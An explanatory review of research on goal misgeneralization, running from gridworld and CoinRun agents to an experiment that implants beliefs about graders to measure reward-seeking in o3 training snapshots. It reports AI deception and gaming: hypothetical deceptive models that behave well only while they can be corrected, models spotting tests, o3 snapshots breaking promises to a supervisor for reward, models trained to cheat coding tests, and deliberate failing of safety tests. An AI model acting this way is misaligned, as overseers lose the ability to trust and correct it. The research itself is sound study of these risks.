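The second condition is the main addition to the ICML definition. Langosco and colleagues require low reward and behavior that a goal predicts better than a fixed rule does, but they don't require that the agent could have done what its designers wanted. Shah and colleagues do require this, because they classify a model's inability to achieve the intended goal as a capability failure.

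CoinRun passes this test fairly easily. DeepMind's replication found the same behavior as the original experiment, and another team later got an agent to go for the coin with very little extra training. But the answer generally depends on how much tuning we allow. With unlimited training, almost any large network could learn almost any task, so every failure would look like a failure of goals. If we allow no tuning, wrong behavior alone can't tell us whether the model lacks the ability or has the wrong goal. "Quickly" has to mean something in between, but the definition doesn't specify how much tuning that is. Everitt and colleagues later estimated language models' abilities from separate subtasks, which is a way to check the same condition without retraining.

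Shah and colleagues state that a model can meet the definition without representing a goal internally. The definition applies equally to a robot that plans a route to the lamp and one that just turns toward green light, provided that both could quickly learn to find the table.

### Shields after the monsters are gone

In Monster Gridworld, an agent moves around a grid that it can see in full. It gets a reward of +1 for each apple it collects and -1 each time a monster attacks it. It can also pick up shields. When a monster attacks an agent with a shield, both the monster and the shield disappear. The best strategy is therefore to collect shields while monsters remain, then collect apples.

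Shah and colleagues trained the agent on episodes of 25 steps and tested it on episodes of 200. Monsters nearly always remain in a 25-step episode, so the agent had little experience of situations where shields are useless. In the long episodes, it kept collecting shields after they had stopped being useful. Agents trained on long episodes learned to switch to apples.

The change at test time is unusually small. The agent lived long enough to reach a situation that short episodes had cut off. The researchers did not move a coin, recolor an object or change the rules.

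Maximilian Kaufmann asked how much adjustment the paper's examples had needed, and Rohin Shah answered from memory that Monster Gridworld had needed quite a bit. The team knew from the beginning which failure it wanted. In one version, the agent ran away from the monsters instead of picking up shields, so the researchers made the monsters faster than the agent. In another, the agent never learned to plan good paths and seemed to move somewhat at random. So Monster Gridworld shows that the failure can happen in a system that learned competently, but it isn't evidence that ordinary training often produces it.

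The team first tried to build a similar game for an agent that never stops learning, but the agent typically didn't even learn to collect shields. They removed the shields to make Tree Gridworld, where the agent is rewarded for chopping trees. It learns to chop as fast as possible and nearly wipes the trees out, although it would earn more in the long run by leaving enough to grow back. The trees eventually recover, and the agent's strategy improves. If the rules were changed slightly so that extinct trees stayed extinct, the agent could learn that it had made a mistake but could never fix it. Anyone who hopes continual learning will correct a wrong goal therefore has to assume that the system does nothing irreversible first.

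### Following the anti-expert

The next agent moves around a simulated three-dimensional world with colored spheres. It earns reward for visiting the spheres in the right order, which changes each episode and isn't given to the agent. In training, the agent is accompanied by an expert bot that visits them in the right order. The agent could find the order by trial and error, but it learns to follow the expert instead.

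Shah and colleagues then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in a wrong order. The agent still followed it and collected repeated penalties. The agent's observations include its reward, so it had information that something had gone wrong. According to Shah, the researchers didn't have to induce this behavior, because the agent came from another research project and already behaved this way.

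It is also the paper's most convincing example of attributing a goal. "Follow the partner" predicts that the agent will take a different path in every new landscape and that a different partner would lead it somewhere else, which no short list of movements would predict.

One reader of the paper thought the example showed a capability failure, since the environment suddenly changed and the agent had no ability to adapt. The objection has some force, because doing what the designers wanted would take two separate skills: leaving the anti-expert and then finding the order alone. Following the wrong partner competently shows that the agent can walk, but not that it can find the order. Shah and colleagues added their capability condition for cases like this. Under that condition, the failure lies in the agent's goal if a little practice with unreliable partners would teach it to ignore them and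 explore.

### "What's 6?"

Gopher is a language model with 280 billion parameters that DeepMind announced in 2021. Shah and colleagues put ten worked examples in its prompt, without retraining it, and they treat these examples as the training data. Each example has an expression with two unknowns, such as $x + y - 3$, and the computer asks the user for the value of each unknown before giving the answer.

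Gopher did well on expressions with one or three unknowns. When an expression contained only numbers, it still asked a question before answering, such as "What's 6?" The ten examples fit the goal of asking for whatever is missing and the goal of asking at least one question equally well.

Gopher can add small numbers, since it does so once it is told that 6 is 6. Adding an example with no unknowns to the prompt would be a very quick form of tuning, and if that stopped the questions, the capability condition would clearly hold. The case for attributing a goal to Gopher is weaker. "Ask something first, then answer" describes the form of the ten similar dialogues in its prompt, and a model that imitated that form would behave the same way without aiming at anything. In stranger circumstances, language models kept some of their competence but behaved so oddly that the team found it hard to attribute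 any simple goal to them.

The paper's other language model is InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained on human ratings to follow instructions. It gives detailed answers to questions that its developers didn't want it to answer, such as how best to rob a grocery store. Ngo and colleagues call this example speculative because the raters, who had instructions during training to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness, might have approved of such answers. If they would have rated a robbery plan highly, the ratings were at fault and the model learned what it was trained to do. The InstructGPT researchers guessed that the raters would have disagreed with one another.

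To classify the failure, we would need to know how the raters would have scored a polite refusal, and we can't learn that by testing the finished model. We can apply a behavioral definition without knowing the network's internals, but we still need to know what training would have rewarded. For large language models, that may be nearly as hard to find out.

### A flight booker with an explicit reward

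An appendix to the paper applies the definition to a system that books flights. This system does have an explicit objective, because it learns a reward function and chooses the flight that maximizes it.

Suppose the cheapest flight was also the earliest in every case the system learned from. The learned reward might then favor early flights, and the system would efficiently book a dawn departure for someone who only wanted to save money. An engineer could find this mistake by checking how the learned reward scores a cheap evening flight, but could not inspect Gopher's tendency to ask questions in the same way.

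PlaNet, an agent that Ngo and colleagues describe, works similarly. It generates many possible action sequences, predicts the outcome of each with a learned model of its environment, and scores the predicted outcomes with a learned reward model.

Under Shah and colleagues' definition, a system undergoes goal misgeneralization if it does the wrong task well and could have done the right one, whether it is more like PlaNet or more like Gopher. The 2019 criterion separates the two kinds of system because it requires an explicit objective and a search that uses it. The same person could accept both views without contradiction, as long as they didn't use "goal" in both senses at once.

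### Is "detect snow" a goal?

One objection to this broad definition is that it covers too much, and image classifiers are the usual test case. A classifier trained to tell huskies from wolves may rely on the background if the wolves in its training photographs tend to stand on snow. Machine learning researchers call this a spurious correlation, and they studied it for years without mentioning goals. In another appendix, Shah and colleagues describe such classifiers as having the goal "detect snow".

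For a classifier, I can't see that the word adds anything.

 

We would predict the same label for every photograph whether we said the classifier "has the goal of detecting snow" or "relies on snow". The classifier gives one answer per photograph, and that answer doesn't change what it sees next, so it has no route to adjust or obstacle to get around. For the agent paired with the anti-expert, "relies on its partner" would leave out most of what we can predict, such as which way the agent will turn when the partner goes behind a hill.

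Ngo and colleagues also trace the game-playing examples to spurious correlations between the reward and some feature of the environment. The two terms are compatible, because "spurious correlation" refers to a coincidence in the training data and "goal misgeneralization" describes what the model does as a result. The term "goal misgeneralization" is useful only when it helps us predict more than we could from the spurious correlation alone.

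Langosco and colleagues had already noted that it is hard to separate capability failures from goal failures in supervised learning, where a model learns from labeled examples. In reinforcement learning, they think capabilities roughly correspond to understanding how the environment works, and goals to understanding what earns reward. They may have limited their definition to reinforcement learning because a classifier has no such division.

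Shah and colleagues do have safeguards. They chose their examples by three criteria:

- The model behaves well in training and badly in the new setting.
- It visibly keeps clear capabilities in the new setting.
- There is some non-trivial task on which it achieves a near-optimal score there, so that its behavior is coherent enough to attribute a goal to it.

Near-optimal performance is the most useful of these, because anyone can check it once someone has named the task. It excludes a robot that drifts toward the dock and drops half its parcels. But an observer can always name the task afterward, and every robot is near-optimal at doing whatever it did. The definition then depends on the word "non-trivial", which the paper gives no way to measure. For example, the robot that turns in circles is excellent at turning in circles, and it could pass the capability condition, because a little training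 under dim lights might well teach it to deliver parcels again. The definition excludes it only if we judge turning in circles to be a trivial task. Langosco and colleagues replaced that judgment with a calculation, but they had to choose the lists that went into it.

The criteria can be hard to apply even to a simple game like keys and chests. Abdel Sadek and colleagues, who scored their agents on both the proxy and the true goal, found it difficult to write down a proxy goal for this game, so they reported the average number of keys the agent carried instead. The levels that separate the two goals have at most three reachable chests, so an agent can't use more than three keys. Carrying more than that is good evidence that the agent overvalues keys, but it doesn't show that the agent performs near-optimally on a named task.

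### Rulers, heuristics and the letter A

Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, doubts that the distinction between goals and capabilities holds outside toy examples. She describes a skin tumor classifier that learned to treat a ruler in the picture as a sign of malignancy and fails to predict malignancy on more varied pictures. One can say that it competently finds rulers, but a hospital would say that it can't diagnose tumors, and would be unlikely to use it. Hadshar argues that if systems with the wrong goals are usually also incompetent, the worst cases may never be deployed.

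The DeepMind definition handles this case better than one might expect. If training on a few pictures without rulers would make the classifier good at diagnosis, it already had the capability, and the failure counts as one of goals. It lacked the capability if it would have to learn about tumors from scratch. Even if "goal" is a strange word here, the difference matters to whoever has to fix the classifier.

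Hadshar also wrote that the examples up to 2023 conclusively showed only "behavioral or functional" goal misgeneralization, since nobody could tell what goal, if any, the systems had learned. She acknowledged that this might not matter, because a capable system that behaves as if it had the wrong goal is misaligned for practical purposes, regardless of what it represents internally.

Victoria Krakovna, who co-wrote the DeepMind paper, had said much the same in AI Impacts' *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence*. Hadshar quotes her as saying the term is meant "maybe more as a shorthand". In her view, the behavior generalizes in a way that is "kind of coherent", so the researchers can present it as a wrong goal, but they can't say that the system has learned one. "Maybe it's just following the wrong heuristic or something," she added. She thought a proper diagnosis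 would need better interpretability tools, which help work out what a network computes. Her modest reading of the paper fits the snow classifier and Gopher well.

Researchers have since applied the term, in its broad sense, to language models. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes models trained by reward on multiple-choice questions whose right answer is always A. The reward is correct for every question, but the models come to pursue the answer's position instead of its content. Further training on unbiased questions reversed the shift, though unevenly. This reversal is relevant to the capability condition, because a model that soon goes back to answering questions properly can't have lost the ability to do so.

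"Choose A" is about as close to "detect snow" as a language model can get. But unlike a classifier, the models also write out their reasoning, which may not reflect how they reached their answer. In an earlier experiment that the paper cites, researchers only rearranged the examples in a prompt so that the answer was always A. The models argued for A without mentioning the pattern, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. So asking a model why it chose an answer isn't a reliable way to find out which goal its behavior serves.

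Other recent work on language models uses a simpler standard, because people usually state the intended goal in the instructions and researchers don't have to infer it. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, by Arike, Donoway and colleagues, defines goal drift as an agent's tendency to deviate from its original objective over time. A drifting agent may not have taken up another goal. To count as goal misgeneralization under the DeepMind definition, it would also have to do some other task well.

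### Two models that behave alike

In each of these examples, someone found a situation in which the intended goal and the other goal lead to different behavior. Shah and colleagues concede that this may not always be possible. They compare two hypothetical future systems, an intended model that does what its designers want and a deceptive model that pursues some other goal. The deceptive model is intelligent enough to know that its designers would penalize it for showing this goal, so it does what they want for as long as they can correct it.

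An aligned model and a deceptive one behave identically in training, so a reward for good behavior gives both the same score, and the learning algorithm could arrive at either. The CoinRun agent also looked like a coin-seeker in training, but it wasn't trying to, and anyone could expose it by moving the coin. A deceptive model would try to recognize the moved coin as a test.

For this reason, Shah and colleagues turn to interpretability as one direction for research. This is close to Hubinger's argument for looking inside the model, although their definition of a goal doesn't require it. These positions are consistent because a definition needn't supply the best way to check whether something meets it. The deceptive model still has a behavioral goal in their sense, since it would behave differently in some situation, but the designers may not be able to create that situation safely.

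Arghal and colleagues give the same reason for adding probes to their behavioral tests. They also point out the reverse problem, in which a system might deliberately fail a safety-relevant test because failing served its purposes, and a purely behavioral measure would record the failure as a lack of ability.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper with Rohin Shah as lead author, calls deceptive alignment the risk its authors are most concerned about. They define it as a system pursuing a long-horizon goal that it knows differs from what people want, and deliberately disempowering humans to achieve that goal. They were most uncertain about whether goal misgeneralization would lead to deceptive alignment. They had examples of goal misgeneralization but had not yet seen it produce a long-horizon goal, and the shield, sphere and "What's 6?" examples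 are not evidence about whether it would.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A more recent experiment shows how far a behavioral method can get with a model that might recognize that it is being tested. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026) reports work by the safety organization Apollo Research and OpenAI. It begins with the CoinRun agent, a famous case of right outputs for wrong reasons, then turns to the reward process itself, a proxy present in all reinforcement learning.

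Language models often train on tasks scored by an automatic grader. A model might learn to do what its users or developers want, or to do whatever it thinks the grader rewards. These goals produce the same behavior when the grader rewards what was intended. More varied training doesn't distinguish them, because the grader also scores every new task, and a model that correctly guesses what it rewards will score highly. In CoinRun, designers could distinguish getting the coin from reaching the end of the level by moving the coin in a few training levels.

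Asking the model to choose between the grader and the user doesn't work well, because some models recognize such a prompt as a test. In one transcript, a model reasons that it should side with users because graders will reward that. It gives the same answer a well-behaved model would, but does so to get reward.

Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs instead of its prompt. They wrote thousands of synthetic documents, such as company memos, news articles and training manuals, that describe a world in which the grader prefers one style of code. They then trained the model on these documents so that it would accept the claim as fact. The documents describe only what the grader or some other authority prefers. They never show an AI model acting on that preference, because the model being trained could then imitate the behavior.

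Their first attempts changed beliefs about one authority at a time, which failed to show whom the model was trying to please. They had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that EU law prefers a certain way of writing lists. The model inferred that OpenAI's leadership must endorse EU law, and wrote its lists that way. Its behavior shifted by about the same amount whichever authority they described.

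The solution was to teach the model two opposing preferences at once. One copy learns that the grader prefers some feature of the code and that the developer prefers its opposite. Another copy learns the reverse. If the feature appears in a share $p_1$ of the first copy's work and a share $p_2$ of the second copy's, the measure is

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}.$$

A positive score means that the model's choices follow the grader's preference. The score compares log odds so that it stays sensitive to changes when a share is close to 0 or 1. Most of the features were matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks, so there was no reason apart from the grader's preference to choose one over the other.

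To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified which authority each version was trained to please. On the other three sets of tasks, its results slightly favored the grader over the users, even for the version trained to please users. The researchers suggest that this version had learned its preference poorly and that the original model already leaned toward the grader. Both explanations are plausible, but they would make a score near zero on an unfamiliar model hard to interpret.

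### Keeping a promise for the grader

They then applied the method to four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a single capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the snapshots increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, though the increase was clear on some sets and uncertain on others. Their choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and EU law, changed comparatively little.

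In the most striking test, which concerns honesty, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a file-editing tool, then finds that it needs the tool to finish its task. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise, and the last column gives the odds ratio calculated from the other two.

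| Snapshot of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 2 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The late snapshot already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any of the documents, so it did not learn to lie from them. The documents about a grader that rewards honesty changed its behavior, even though they also described a leadership that wanted the task finished. So the late snapshot kept its promises when it believed the grader would reward that. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar pattern.

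Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to cheat on coding tests. This training raised the average shift toward the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. The synthetic documents never mentioned the tricks the models had learned, so the training seems to have taught at least gpt-oss-120b something broader than those tricks.

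The promise experiment satisfies the DeepMind definition better than several of DeepMind's own examples. The late snapshot can keep a promise, since one copy did so 91% of the time, and in both conditions it mostly does what it believes the grader will reward. As with InstructGPT, however, it is unclear whether the original training was correct. If o3's actual grader rewarded finished tasks regardless of broken promises, then the model learned what it was rewarded for, and the fault lies in the specification.

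### What the measurement can say about goals

Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking more strictly than Shah and colleagues define a goal. A reward-seeking model must represent the grader and act on its beliefs about the grader, so a model that reliably earns reward without any notion of reward doesn't count. They still measure this by behavior, which seems reasonable because a model that didn't represent a grader couldn't use a memo about the grader's preferences to choose which quotation marks to write. The result doesn't show where the representation is, or whether the model searches over options.

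They also cite evidence from inside a model. Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 internally distinguishes training environments that are easier to cheat in from harder ones. When Anthropic suppressed the model's representation of the grader, the model's behavior changed and it earned less reward in training. The two kinds of evidence support each other, although they come from different models.

The method limits what can be concluded about goals. Training on 20 million tokens of documents produces a new model, so findings about it may not hold for the original. Only one training run showed the upward trend, mostly on short programming tasks. The documents may also make one authority more vivid than another, which could bias a single score but can't explain why the score rose between snapshots trained on the same documents. Later snapshots might have absorbed the documents better, but the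 researchers examined this possibility and didn't think it could account for the rise. A more capable model might also detect that the belief was implanted and hide its preference.

Even a perfect score would not show what the model's ultimate goal is. Højmark and colleagues distinguish a model whose ultimate goal is the grader's approval from one that pursues approval as a means to another goal, such as keeping its developers from modifying it. Both follow the grader, so both get the same score. Their behavior should differ once they believe the grader no longer has power over them, since the second would then have no reason to keep pleasing it. Researchers could try to instill that belief too, but the experiment did not.

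There may be more than two candidates. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that people who look only for a desire for reward will miss similar motivations that are at least about as plausible and carry different risks. As with the keys and chests, each new candidate requires another test to distinguish it from the rest, and these tests are harder to build when the model can recognize them.
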